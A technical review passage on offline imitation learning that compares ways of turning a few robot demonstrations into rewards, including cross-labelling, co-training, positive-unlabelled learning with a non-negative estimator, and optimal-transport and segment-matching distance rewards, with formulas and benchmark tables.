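With cross-labelling, none of the 57 good logs is labelled by a model that trained on it, but three demonstrations don't divide evenly, so one model gets two and the other gets one. The model with one demonstration sees 1,000 positive states from a single episode, and then has to recognise good running in the other half of the data, which includes about 28 good logs. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) gives some idea of the risk. In tests on two games, a discriminator's overfitting fell drastically as the number of expert frames grew.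 In the game Enduro, a discriminator that received a compact encoding of the screen also overfitted less with 1,024 frames than one that received raw images did with about 16 times as many. Training a model on one demonstration is therefore probably less risky with joint angles than with camera images.

The demonstrations and the logs can be divided differently. Two models could train on all three demonstrations and opposite halves of the logs, then each label the other half, which would leave only the demonstrations labelled in-sample. Three models can label everything out of sample if each leaves out a different demonstration and a different third of the logs, trains on the rest, and labels what it left out.

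| Scheme | Models | Demonstrations per model | Logs per model | Good logs labelled in-sample | Demonstrations labelled in-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 3 | 297 | 57 | 3 |
| ORIL's half split | 1 | 3 | 148 | about 28 | 3 |
| Opposite halves, shared demonstrations | 2 | 3 | 148 or 149 | 0 | 3 |
| Cross-labelling | 2 | 1 or 2 | 148 or 149 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving one demonstration out | 3 | 2 | 198 | 0 | 0 |

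Neither ORIL nor TGR-i used the third or fifth scheme. With three demonstrations, leaving one out looks better than cross-labelling because every model trains on more than one demonstration. It would also make the rewards for demonstrations and good logs more comparable. Under ORIL's split, a demonstration may get a reward of nearly 1 while an equally good log gets 0.4, so the critic assigns higher values to the particular states in the demonstrations.

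The main drawback, apart from computing time, is that separately trained models may differ in scale. If one gives good running a reward of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the critic is trained on a difference between episodes that comes only from the random split. With 161 demonstrations, five or ten groups would be enough, so there is no need to train 161 models. With two demonstrations, leaving one out is the same as cross-labelling. Fish Swim has only one demonstration, which has to stay in-sample.

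### Does labelling held-out episodes help the policy?

The most direct test uses a different kind of label. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies on demonstrations and the robot's own earlier attempts. A value network, which estimates the return from a state, learned from attempts whose outcomes were known. It then scored each sequence of 20 actions, and the top 30% in each task got a positive mark. The policy trained on both good and bad sequences, with the mark as an extra input, and always received a positive mark when run.

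The researchers compared a value network that scored its own training episodes with networks that scored only episodes from folds they had not trained on. Success rates are percentages on two simulated benchmarks, averaged over five training runs.

| Scoring | Updates per network | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin (randomised) | Error on held-out returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training episodes | 8,000 | 84.8 | 43.4 | 0.054 |
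| Two folds | 8,000 | 87.0 | 45.2 | 0.048 |
| Five folds | 8,000 | 84.7 | 43.3 | 0.047 |
| Two folds, same total updates | 4,000 | 84.1 | 42.7 | not given |

Two folds beat in-sample scoring by about two points, but the other results make it hard to attribute this gain to the held-out labels. Five folds gave the lowest error on held-out returns but no gain in success. When the total number of updates was equal, two folds did slightly worse than no folds. Many other small changes to the default settings, such as marking the top 20% or 40% as positive, also lowered performance by two to three points, so the system may have been tuned around two folds.

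The case for a split is probably stronger in ORIL than this result suggests. ORIL's training targets for good logs are wrong, so fitting them too closely pushes those logs' scores towards failure. The value network's targets came from real outcomes, so fitting them too closely makes its scores noisy without pushing down the score of every good attempt.

### Two models that label data for each other

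Cross-labelling is a form of *co-training*, in which two models supply labels for each other. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, used it for a related problem, where the demonstrations themselves are a mixture of expert and poor behaviour and the policy can collect new episodes. Their method, RIL-Co, splits the demonstrations into halves D₁ and D₂ and trains a classifier on each. The first classifier, g₁, minimises

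½ E[ ℓ(g₁) ] over D₁ + ¼ E[ ℓ(−g₁) ] over P₁ + ¼ E[ ℓ(−g₁) ] over the policy's own episodes,

where a positive output means "expert" and P₁ contains samples from D₂ that the second classifier rates as poor. The second classifier trains in the same way on D₂, with bad examples that the first one picks from D₁. The loss ℓ is *symmetric*, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant.

Unlike the models in TGR-i, each classifier here labels its own training data. This does less harm than in ORIL because training pushes the output on that data towards "expert", so a sample that the classifier still rejects is probably poor. On four simulated walking robots, RIL-Co did better than a version with one classifier that labelled data for itself. But when all the demonstrations came from an expert, GAIL tended to do better than RIL-Co. Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest this may be because the exchanged labels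 introduce a bias.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They write that co-training can only partly reduce a classifier's overconfidence, and that once errors start to accumulate, they keep making it worse at classifying the demonstrations. They trained on data from six simulated demonstrators, with either half or a tenth of the data expert on average. On a simulated four-legged robot, the co-training method had average returns of 102 with half expert data and 2 with a tenth, while GAIL trained on the same mixed data had 1,387 and 1,440. On a two-legged robot, co-training did better, with 1,187 and 1,140 against 949 and 738 for GAIL.

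These results are a poor test of co-training because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the method assumes that more than half of the demonstrations are expert. In theory, RIL-Co should struggle on their data even if the exchanged labels are perfect. Tangkaratt and colleagues prove that the classifier's loss is then a constant plus (α − κ/2) times the loss it would have with correct labels, where α is the expert share of the demonstrations and κ is the share of the policy's behaviour that matches the expert's. With α = 0.1, the factor turns negative once κ passes 0.2, and the classifier that minimises the loss then rates expert behaviour as poor. With α = 0.5, the factor shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches the expert. The low returns may therefore have little to do with errors that build up between the two classifiers.

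Pan and colleagues' tests of their own method provide better evidence that errors accumulate. The method uses a single scoring model, which repeatedly selects the demonstration data it scores as expert and then trains on that selection. The table gives average returns on the four-legged robot.

| Relabelling | Half of the data expert | A tenth expert |
|---|---|---|
| None after the start | 5,593 | 3,316 |
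| Until the labels settle | 6,085 | 5,932 |
| Throughout training | 2,130 | 1,018 |

Relabelling helped a lot when the first labels were poor. When a tenth of the data was expert, the share of truly expert samples among those chosen rose from 52% to 98%. But relabelling indefinitely was worse than not relabelling. The researchers stop once no more than a few dozen of the 30,000 samples change labels in each of five successive rounds. They attribute the harm from later rounds to the policy, whose behaviour is still used as bad examples in training even as it becomes more expert. Good episodes in fixed logs are also used as bad examples, so it seems wise to limit the rounds of TGR-i in the same way.

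A shadow that appears in only one demonstration doesn't help a model recognise episodes in the other half. But more rounds cannot remove an error that both models share, such as rewarding the presence of the lamp that lit every demonstration.

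## How can good behaviour in the logs be kept from counting as failure?

Splitting the data changes which logs a reward model trains on, but the good logs that stay in training still have a target of 0. *Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning* corrects the target. It trains a classifier from known positives, here the demonstrations, and a mixture of unknown positives and negatives, here the logs. It also needs the *positive share* η, the assumed fraction of good data in the logs. With unlimited data and the right η, it scores good states correctly. With few demonstrations and a large network, the correction alone encourages more memorisation, and the loss needs a further change to prevent this.

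### Estimating the loss on failures that nobody has marked

Suppose someone had sorted the logs into good and bad. A reward model could then minimise

η · E[ −log R(s) ] over good states + (1 − η) · E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over bad states.

The demonstrations can stand in for the good states. Nobody has marked any bad states, but the logs are a mixture of the two. If p_F(s) is the density of state s in the bad logs, then

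p_U(s) = η p_E(s) + (1 − η) p_F(s).

An average over the logs splits in the same proportions. Applying this to the cost of treating a state as a failure, and moving one term across, gives

(1 − η) · E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over bad states
= E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over logged states − η · E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over demonstration states.

Everything on the right can be computed from the available data. In Cheetah Run, 57 of the 297 logs are good, so η is 0.192. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to every state in the good region and 0.1 to every other state. When treated as failures, these states have losses of 2.30 and 0.105 respectively, so the average loss over the logs is 0.192 × 2.30 + 0.808 × 0.105 = 0.527. The demonstration states all lie in the good region, so each has a loss of 2.30. Subtracting 0.192 × 2.30 leaves 0.085, which is the bad logs' contribution.

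The full PU loss is therefore

η · E[ −log R(s) ] over demonstration states
+ E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over logged states
− η · E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over demonstration states.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) credits du Plessis and colleagues (2014) with the first unbiased estimate of this kind.

### What the correction does to the scores

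Minimising the PU loss separately at each state gives

R(s) = η p_E(s) / p_U(s),

as long as this is at most 1. Since η p_E(s) is the good logs' part of p_U(s), the score is the probability that a logged state like s comes from a good episode. In the good region of Cheetah Run, p_U(s) is 0.192 of p_E(s), so the score rises from 0.84 to 1.

The table compares the plain loss with the PU loss at the correct η and at η = 0.5, the value Żołna and colleagues used in ORIL.

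| Kind of state | Plain loss | PU, η = 0.19 | PU, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good region, never visited by bad logs | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good region, where bad logs spend a fifth of their steps | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Equally common in demonstrations and logs | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Half as common in demonstrations as in logs | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With the right η, the correction also lowers some scores. An opening state that every episode passes through scores 0.5 under the plain loss. The correction lowers this to 0.19, the share of logged episodes that turn out well. This widens the gap between neutral states and good ones.

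With unlimited data, PU learning would rescale ORIL's reward without reversing the order of any two states. Both formulas depend only on the ratio of p_E(s) to p_U(s), and both rise with it until the PU score reaches 1. The rescaling can still matter because the critic adds up rewards over many steps, so after rescaling, a long stay in mediocre states can outweigh a short stay in good ones.

### Why the correction makes memorisation more attractive

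On a demonstration state, the two terms of the PU loss combine into

−η log( R(s) / (1 − R(s)) ),

which is −η times the network's raw output. Under the plain loss, the upward push on a demonstration's raw output fades as the score approaches 1. Here the push is always η, however high the score already is.

A memorising model that gives 0.999 to the three Cheetah Run demonstrations and 0.001 to all the logs has a PU loss of about −1.33. If those scores move to 0.999999 and 0.000001, the loss falls to −2.65, and it can keep falling without limit. A model that has learned the task and gives 0.999 to the whole good region has a loss of about 0.001, because its high scores on good logs cancel the subtracted term. The correction removes the bias from false negatives, but it also makes the gain from memorising unlimited, whereas under the plain loss it was at most 0.53.

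Kiryo and colleagues showed the effect on handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones, using 100 known even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The training loss kept falling and went below zero. On test digits, the network started out better than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, but ended up worse.

### A floor under the estimated loss

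A loss on failures cannot really be negative, since it is an average of numbers that are at least zero. If the estimate drops below zero, the sample must be misleading, or the network has learned to tell the demonstrations from equally good logs. Kiryo and colleagues therefore put a floor under that part of the loss:

η · E[ −log R(s) ] over demonstration states
+ max{ 0, E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over logged states − η · E[ −log(1 − R(s)) ] over demonstration states }.

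This is the *non-negative estimator*. The memorising model's loss is now about 0 instead of −1.33, and greater confidence gains it almost nothing.

With a floor alone, the second part of the loss would stop affecting training while the first part kept raising the demonstrations' scores. The training algorithm instead computes the estimated loss on failures for each small random batch. If the estimate is at least −β, where β is a tolerance for noise, the network takes an ordinary training step. If it is lower, the algorithm ignores the rest of the loss and takes a step that *raises* the estimate. This lowers the demonstrations' scores and raises those of the logs, which partly undoes the memorisation. A factor γ can make these reversed steps smaller, but the main experiments used full-sized steps and no tolerance.

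Kiryo and colleagues tested the estimator on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, with 1,000 known positives in each. The estimator overfitted on all four without a floor, and adding the floor prevented this.

They also gave the algorithm values of η from 20% too low to 20% too high. Values that were too low generally did more harm, and on one image dataset the best result came from a value 20% too high. Cheetah Run, where the true share is 0.192, may show why. If η is set to 0.15, the ideal model can get its loss no lower than about 0.10, while the memorising model still reaches 0. If η is slightly too high, both can reach 0. Kiryo and colleagues offer the related explanation that a larger η takes the estimator further from the version that overfits.

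### Which logs should get the high scores?

The floor removes the advantage of memorising, but it doesn't make a memorising model score worse than one that has learned the task. In Cheetah Run, both models have a loss close to 0. The reversed steps only partly separate the two, by preventing the estimated loss on failures from staying far below 0.

Suppose the demonstrations all score 0.999. The estimate is then zero if any 57 of the 297 logs, even bad ones, also score 0.999 and the rest score 0. It is also zero if every logged state scores 0.73, and that reward doesn't distinguish good logs from bad ones. The loss fixes roughly how high the logs score overall, but giving the high scores to the good logs depends on the network's tendency to treat similar states alike. Xu and Denil make the same point when they ask for network designs that would generalise better under this loss.

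The theoretical guarantee is also weak with so few demonstrations. Kiryo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed classifier, the error of the estimated loss shrinks in proportion to

η/√n_E + 1/√n_U,

where n_E and n_U are the numbers of independent positive and unlabelled examples. Counting every state in Cheetah Run gives 0.005. But neighbouring states are nearly identical, and counting the 3 demonstrations and 297 logs as single examples gives 0.17, about thirty times as much. The truth lies somewhere between the two.

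### Tests on held-out demonstrations

Xu and Denil were the first to use the non-negative estimator in this line of work. They trained GAIL's discriminator with it, using the learning policy's own past episodes as the unlabelled data. They compared this method against GAIL with augmentation and dropout, using 50 demonstrations each for the walker and lifting tasks and 200 for stacking.

On the walker, both the PU version and GAIL came close to expert performance. In lifting, the PU version nearly matched the expert and learned much faster than GAIL. It did not fully solve stacking, but it did much better than GAIL.

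In the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator gradually stopped classifying held-out demonstrations as successes, even with augmentation. With the PU loss, the discriminator kept classifying all the held-out and training demonstrations as successes. Both discriminators rejected nearly all of a held-out set of failures, so the PU version was not simply classifying everything as a success. This is direct evidence of less memorisation, which ORIL's tests do not provide.

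As the policy improved, the PU discriminator also classified more of the policy's episodes as successes, until the share roughly matched η. This match is partly built in because the loss pulls the share of high scores towards η, so the share cannot measure how often the policy succeeds.

When η was low, the discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure, and when it was high, as a success. At 0.5 it classified both held-out sets correctly, and the policy performed best. Xu and Denil found this value by trying several. They warn that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and that a fixed η is not strictly correct when the policy keeps improving. ORIL's logs don't change, so the true share of successes in them is constant.

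They also gave the irrelevant objects on the table different shapes in the demonstrations and in the policy's environment, so that a discriminator could separate the two without using any information about the task. The PU version did better than GAIL here too. This is a little surprising, since PU learning was meant to handle false negatives, not irrelevant cues. The floor may explain the result. A network that separates the two sets by the shapes alone gives high scores to demonstrations and low scores to all the policy's episodes. The estimated loss on failures then goes negative and the reversed steps begin. These steps push the network away from relying on the shapes, though not towards any particular alternative.

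Another experiment better isolates the effect of the floor. Xu and Denil trained ordinary reward models on states annotated with true rewards, and found that policies learned to exploit the models' errors. In lifting, one policy dropped the object while the gripper was outside the camera's view and still collected a high reward. Xu and Denil then trained a PU discriminator to recognise states that resembled the annotated ones, and set the reward to zero in all other states. With this floor, the lifting policy performed about as well as one trained on true rewards, while the version without it did about as well as the methods that used no PU learning.

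### ORIL without the floor

Żołna and colleagues adopted PU learning for ORIL a year later, but their published loss and algorithm have no floor, and they set η to 0.5 on every task. They recommend this variant, combined with augmentation and the split.

| Task | General regularisation only | With PU learning | Change | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 303 | 305 | +2 | 325 |
| Insertion | 241 | 260 | +19 | 302 |
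| Slide | 173 | 214 | +41 | 312 |
| Stack Banana | 232 | 257 | +25 | 300 |

The average gain is 22 points, compared with less than 4 for TRAIL, and no task got worse. The gains on Slide and Stack Banana are much larger than the variation between training runs. Nobody has reported results for ORIL with both PU learning and TRAIL.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the theory. On Cheetah Run, 0.5 is more than twice the true share. Even with unlimited data, the loss then has no minimum, because it can keep falling wherever demonstrations are more than twice as common as logs. If the network cannot yet tell the demonstrations from the good logs, the demonstrations push their shared output up with a constant strength of 0.5, while the good logs push it down with a strength of at most 0.19. The output quickly rises towards 1 across the whole region, including for any bad logs that pass through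 it.

This may be why a large η helped. It gives the good logs high scores early on, before the network has learned to recognise individual demonstrations. Nothing in the loss stops the network from memorising them later, and doing so lowers the loss more than it would with the correct η. ORIL must have relied on augmentation, the split and a limited number of updates to limit memorisation. The final squeezing step also helps, since it keeps the reward below 1 however large the raw output grows.

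For the arm tasks, 0.5 may be less wrong than it looks. Żołna and colleagues say that about a quarter of the 8,000 episodes succeeded. Drawing one success in 16 should then have given about 125 demonstrations per task, but there were between 161 and 298. Multiplying those counts by 16 suggests that about 32% of the Box episodes and 60% of the Stack Banana episodes succeeded. Cloning all the data also worked best on Stack Banana, which is consistent with a higher share of successes.

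Another of their experiments changed the true share of good episodes but kept η the same. They doubled the logs of four Control Suite tasks by adding episodes from poor policies, which cut the share from about 18% to 9%. ORIL's score rose by 10% on Finger Turn Hard and by 1% on Walker Walk, but fell by 13% on Fish Swim and by 27% on Humanoid Run. Cloning all the data scored worse on every task. So ORIL tolerates a badly wrong η on some tasks, though the drops on the other two tasks could come from the poorer data as much as from the reward.

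Adding the floor to ORIL without changing η could make the reward model worse. On Cheetah Run, the reversed steps would then push the network to score the equivalent of half the logs, about 148, as highly as the demonstrations, although only 57 are good. Someone could easily get a better η by watching 50 randomly chosen logs and counting the good ones, which would give an estimated share of 0.19 with a standard error of about 0.06.

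### Weighted cloning and safe negatives

Several later methods keep the PU classifier but use its output to decide which logged actions to copy. Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC, 2022) trains the classifier and the policy in turn. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of PU loss, again without a floor. The classifier receives the state, the action and the current policy's log-probability for that action. Its output helps set how strongly the policy copies the action.

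*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) uses PU learning to select negative examples from the logs before the main training. Its method, TAILO, trains a preliminary classifier with the non-negative estimator and ranks all logged episodes by their average score. The lowest 80% become "safe" negatives. A new classifier then learns to separate the demonstrations from these episodes only, usually with the plain loss.

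In Cheetah Run, the lowest-ranked 80% would be about 238 logs, and 240 logs are bad. With a perfect preliminary ranking, the new classifier would therefore be trained on no false negatives. If the preliminary classifier had memorised the demonstrations and ranked the logs at random, about 46 of the 57 good logs would still count as failures. TAILO doesn't select safe positives in the same way, because an episode with one useful stretch may have a mediocre average.

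TAILO then copies each logged action with the weight

W(s_i, a_i) = Σ_j γ^j exp( α log( R(s_{i+j}) / (1 − R(s_{i+j})) ) ),

where j counts the steps that follow in the same episode, and α sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. An action gets a large weight if the episode later reaches states like the expert's, so there is no critic to train.

Yan and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots with one expert episode and a million steps of random behaviour, mixed with 200 or only 40 unmarked expert episodes. They kept η at 0.2, while the true share was about 17% with 200 expert episodes and 4% with 40. With 40, TAILO still beat all the baselines on the four walking robots, while ORIL often diverged. They report that the results are not sensitive to η. TAILO also uses a different reward formula from ORIL and has no critic, so the comparison can't show that the safe negatives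 in its PU method made the difference. The method also depends on the logs containing at least some stretches of expert behaviour.

### Does the gain grow with the number of good logs?

If PU learning works by removing false negatives, it should do nothing when the logs contain no good episodes and help more as the number of good episodes grows. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of this. Its method, ROIDA, trains a classifier on states and actions with the non-negative estimator. It limits the classifier's output d to between 0.1 and 0.9 and uses log(d/(1 − d)) as the reward. The policy copies logged actions whose reward is above 1, and a critic trained on all the data steers it back towards familiar states.

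The experiment used five demonstrations and 1,000 random episodes, with up to five more expert episodes hidden in the logs. The table shows how many points PU learning added over an ordinary classifier, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

| Expert episodes in the logs | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| 3 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +3.7 | +7.8 |
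| 5 | +6.2 | +8.0 | +3.7 | +7.6 |

The gains follow the pattern the theory predicts, but they are larger than it can explain. Half-cheetah episodes all have the same length, so five expert episodes among 1,005 make up 0.5% of the logged steps. With unlimited data, the plain loss would already give good states a reward of 0.995, which leaves almost no bias to remove. The 8-point gain may be partly chance, since scores varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs. The floor may also act as a general regulariser, whatever the share of good logs.

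ORIL did poorly in the same experiments. On the hopper it averaged 12, compared with 67 for cloning the five demonstrations, 76 for DWBC and 87 for ROIDA. Almost all the logs here were random, very different from the mixed data ORIL was designed for.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) derives a new non-negative version of the estimator for data in which one class is rare and some unlabelled positives are hard to separate from negatives. Robot logs often have both problems.

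### Failures made to order

Another option is to create negative examples instead of using the unlabelled logs as negatives. In *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) pair recorded states with actions from other moments, from other episodes or from a random generator. These mismatched pairs are very likely to be poor examples. Classifiers learn to separate them from the demonstrations, then score whole logged episodes and vote on each one. The selected episodes become the new positives, and the process repeats until fewer than 2% of the episodes change classification.

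This method sorted 99.6% of episodes correctly on average across datasets from a three-fingered robot and two simulated walking robots, compared with 89.7% for PU learning without a floor and 88.3% with one. The floor didn't help here, even though there were very few known positives (0.4% of the episodes in the robot data). On the hardest dataset, where the physical robot had to lift a cube, the figures were 99.2%, 69.4% and 64.8%, in the same order. The trick can't be applied directly to ORIL's reward model, because that model has no action input to mismatch.

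Żołna, Saharia and colleagues do something similar with instructions in their grid world. They replace the instruction in a recorded episode with a different one, so that a successful trip to the yellow key becomes a failed attempt to reach the red ball. A discriminator trained only on such pairs learns little about the agent's own behaviour, so they add others to stop the agent from exploiting the first one's errors. The agent then approached a 100% success rate, where plain GAIL had failed. The method needs logs from several tasks, with a label for each.

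Real failures would be better still, if someone can supply them. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) assumes a set of demonstrations known to be undesirable as well as expert ones. Xu and Denil had already described a loss that combines known successes, known failures and unlabelled data, but they did not test it.

### When demonstrations are not a random sample

The derivation assumes that the demonstrations are a random sample of the good behaviour in the logs. ORIL's experiments are set up to meet this assumption, but it would fail if a human operator recorded three careful demonstrations for a robot whose logs come from old policies.

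Consider again two equally good ways of running, where the demonstrations use one in 90% of their states and the good logs use each half the time. The plain loss gives the rarer way 0.51. With the correct η, the PU formula gives it

0.192 × 0.1 / 0.096 = 0.20,

so the correction makes the false negatives worse. For the commoner way the formula gives 1.8, which is impossible as a probability, and without a floor the loss falls there without limit.

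The floor helps here because it applies to the total rather than to each state. The surplus from the more common way can offset high scores on the rarer one, so a model that scores both near 1 reaches a loss of almost 0. But the surplus can also offset high scores on bad logs, so a model that gives those scores has no higher loss.

The comparison by Wang, McCarthy and colleagues breaks the assumption too. For the three-fingered robot, they used the episodes with the highest returns as known positives, and these need not be typical of the expert. This may have held back the standard PU methods on that data, although the researchers blame the variety of starting positions and goals. They also count only data from one particular expert as positive, so in some of their datasets the classifier had to reject episodes from another expert that was just as skilful. That makes sense for cloning, where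 mixing two styles can harm the policy, but a reward model that did the same would give good behaviour a low reward.

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) makes a similar criticism of weighting logged data by its resemblance to the expert's. Useful behaviour in states the expert does not visit gets a small weight, so the policy learns mostly from the few demonstrations. The paper proposes judging a logged action by whether it improves on the current policy.

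The demonstrations may also contain mistakes. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) argues that PU versions of GAIL then fail because the agent still imitates every demonstration equally. Its method instead treats the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the agent's own behaviour as the known class. This suits an agent that keeps producing new episodes, but in ORIL's setting the logs are also a mixture, so the classifier would have no known class.

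## Can demonstrations be turned into rewards without a classifier?

Rewards can be based on distance instead of a classifier, with logged states earning more the closer they are to the demonstrations. This avoids treating the logs as failures. On simulated walking robots, such rewards have worked almost as well as the true reward with a single demonstration, at least with one popular offline algorithm. But the distance measure must reflect the task, and the simplest version can reward a robot for never leaving its starting position.

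### What a distance prevents and what it needs

Let d(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest demonstration state, and let the reward be

R(s) = exp(−β d(s)),

where β sets how fast the reward falls. With β = 5, a demonstration state gets 1, a logged state at a distance of 0.1 gets 0.61, and one at a distance of 1 gets 0.007. The formula has no weights to train, so it cannot learn to pick out the demonstration states and give 0 to everything else. A good logged state near a demonstration gets a high reward however many such states the logs contain. False negatives in the training labels don't arise, because there are no training labels.

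A bad choice of β can bring the flat reward back. With β = 100, the state at a distance of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.00005. But this happens only if someone chooses such a value, whereas a classifier can produce the same result simply as its training loss falls.

The distance has to capture everything about the task that the reward should reflect. As with smoothness limits, raw pixels are a poor basis for it, and with joint readings the units matter. The choice of formula also matters. Many of these methods use *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two states treated as vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths, so the states (1, 2) and (2, 4) are at distance 0 even if one robot is moving twice as fast as the other.

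Irrelevant cues can do less damage to a distance reward than to a classifier. If every log was filmed under a different lamp from the demonstrations, the change in lighting adds roughly the same amount to every distance, so the better log may still be closer to the demonstrations. A classifier could give all the logs 0. But if all the demonstrations show one way of running, a distance reward can't detect that another way is equally good.

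### Nearest states, transport and segments

Write e₁, …, e_N for the demonstration's states, s₁, …, s_T for those of a logged episode, and c for the distance between two states. The *nearest-state reward* is

r(s_t) = −min_j c(s_t, e_j).

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, match whole episodes instead. Their method, OTR, treats the two episodes as piles of sand of equal weight. Each logged state holds 1/T of the sand, and each demonstration state must receive 1/N. A plan μ says how much sand moves from each s_t to each e_j. The method finds the plan with the lowest total cost, Σ μ_tj c(s_t, e_j), and charges each logged state for its part:

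r(s_t) = −Σ_j μ_tj c(s_t, e_j).

In practice, a small extra term spreads the sand more evenly, which makes the plan quick to compute.

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025, revised 2026) presents a simpler rule called *segment matching*. The rule cuts the demonstration into T consecutive pieces of nearly equal length and compares s_t only with the states in piece t. If the demonstration is shorter than the logged episode, the rule compares the leftover logged states with the demonstration's last state.

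The example of a robot moving along a line shows the difference. The demonstration visits positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the distance between two states is the gap between their positions. The table gives the average distance per step, so lower is better.

| Logged episode | Positions | Nearest state | Transport | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, slightly off | 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
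| Same run, one step late | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standing still | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Same run backwards | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The nearest-state reward scores standing still higher than a real run that is slightly off. Optimal transport avoids this because it must match every demonstration state to a share of the run, but it ignores the order of the states, so it gives the backwards run a perfect score. Segment matching avoids both errors, but it assumes that the robot moves at about the demonstrator's speed, so it penalizes a harmless delay.

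Real states usually include velocities, which distinguish a running robot from a standing one, so the nearest-state reward is less naive in practice than in this example on a line.

### One demonstration and nine datasets

Dong and colleagues compared these rewards on nine D4RL datasets, three for each of three simulated robots (hopper, half-cheetah and walker). "Medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" from everything that policy did while learning, and "medium-expert" from equal amounts of medium and expert behaviour. The demonstration for each dataset was its episode with the highest true return. They also included TemporalOT, a version of optimal transport that only matches time steps that are close together.

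The policies were trained with IQL, which copies logged actions with weights from a critic, and with ReBRAC, a stronger actor–critic algorithm that penalises departures from the logged actions. Expert performance on a dataset scores 100, and the table gives the sum over nine datasets, so expert performance totals 900. Cloning all the data scored 454.

| Reward | IQL | ReBRAC, tuned for each reward | ReBRAC, default settings |
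|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest state | 679 | 758 | 748 |
| Transport | 662 | 752 | 729 |
| TemporalOT | 695 | 759 | 731 |
| Segments | 709 | 759 | 680 |
| True reward | 709 | 796 | 796 |

With IQL, segment matching scored as well as the true reward. It beat the nearest-state reward by 30 points, but this is weak evidence that time order matters, since 25 of those points come from one dataset, medium-expert hopper, where the nearest-state score had a standard deviation of 38 between training runs. Implementation details can also change scores by nearly this much. Luo and colleagues got 686 for transport in their own experiments, 24 points more than Dong and colleagues got.

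The ranking of the methods depends on the distance used. When straight-line distance replaced cosine distance, transport rose to 698 and the nearest-state reward to 692, while segments fell to 691 and TemporalOT to 660. On these nine datasets, straight-line distance was worse only for the two rewards that use time order, although Dong and colleagues describe it as generally worse. The experiments therefore don't settle which of the four rewards is best, though all four are far better than cloning.

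That is partly because a method can do well on these datasets by finding the good episodes. Luo and colleagues report a total of 666 for cloning the best tenth of each dataset, chosen by true return, without a critic. Measuring distance to one good episode in a sensible way should find many of the others.

With ReBRAC, the stronger learner, the nearest-state reward fell 38 points short of the true reward, a gap that doesn't show up with IQL. The three half-cheetah datasets account for 27 of those points. In those datasets, the true reward keeps rising as the robot runs faster, while a distance reward peaks when the robot runs like the demonstration. In the medium data, the demonstration is only the best run of a mediocre policy. This probably explains much of the gap, although Dong and colleagues didn't test it.

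The tuned scores are also biased upward, because for each reward and dataset the researchers tried 25 combinations of two settings and kept the one that scored best under the true reward. Segment matching scored 2.4 on medium half-cheetah data with the default settings and 44.5 after tuning.

With IQL, the nearest-state reward scored highest on six maze datasets in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. Its total was 404, compared with 390 for the true reward, 385 for transport, 384 for segments and 103 for cloning. The eight robot-hand datasets are of little use for comparing these methods, because even the true reward scored close to 0 on the door, hammer and ball-moving tasks.

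Dong and colleagues adapt Yu and colleagues' bound on zero labels to explain why a reward based on the nearest expert state is often enough. They expect this reward to match the transport reward when the logs are very poor or very good. On the three medium-replay datasets, the nearest-state reward scored higher, with a total of 200 against 161. But the bound treats the transport reward as the true reward, so it compares two substitutes for the task reward and doesn't show that either leads to good behaviour.

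### When the order of states matters

Some distance rewards performed worse with more demonstrations. Dong and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations with IQL on all 23 offline datasets. For each logged episode, they computed rewards against each demonstration separately and kept the set with the highest total. As they added demonstrations, scores declined for the nearest-state and transport rewards but held up for the segment and TemporalOT rewards.

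Their explanation is that, with more demonstrations, a state is more likely to lie close to some demonstration at the wrong stage of the task. Another possible cause is that the demonstrations were the episodes with the highest returns, so each additional one was a little worse than those before. But falling quality can't fully explain the decline, because the rewards with time order used the same demonstrations and didn't suffer. Luo and colleagues saw no decline on the nine walking datasets, where transport's score rose from 686 with one demonstration to 694 with ten, so the harm may occur mainly in other tasks.

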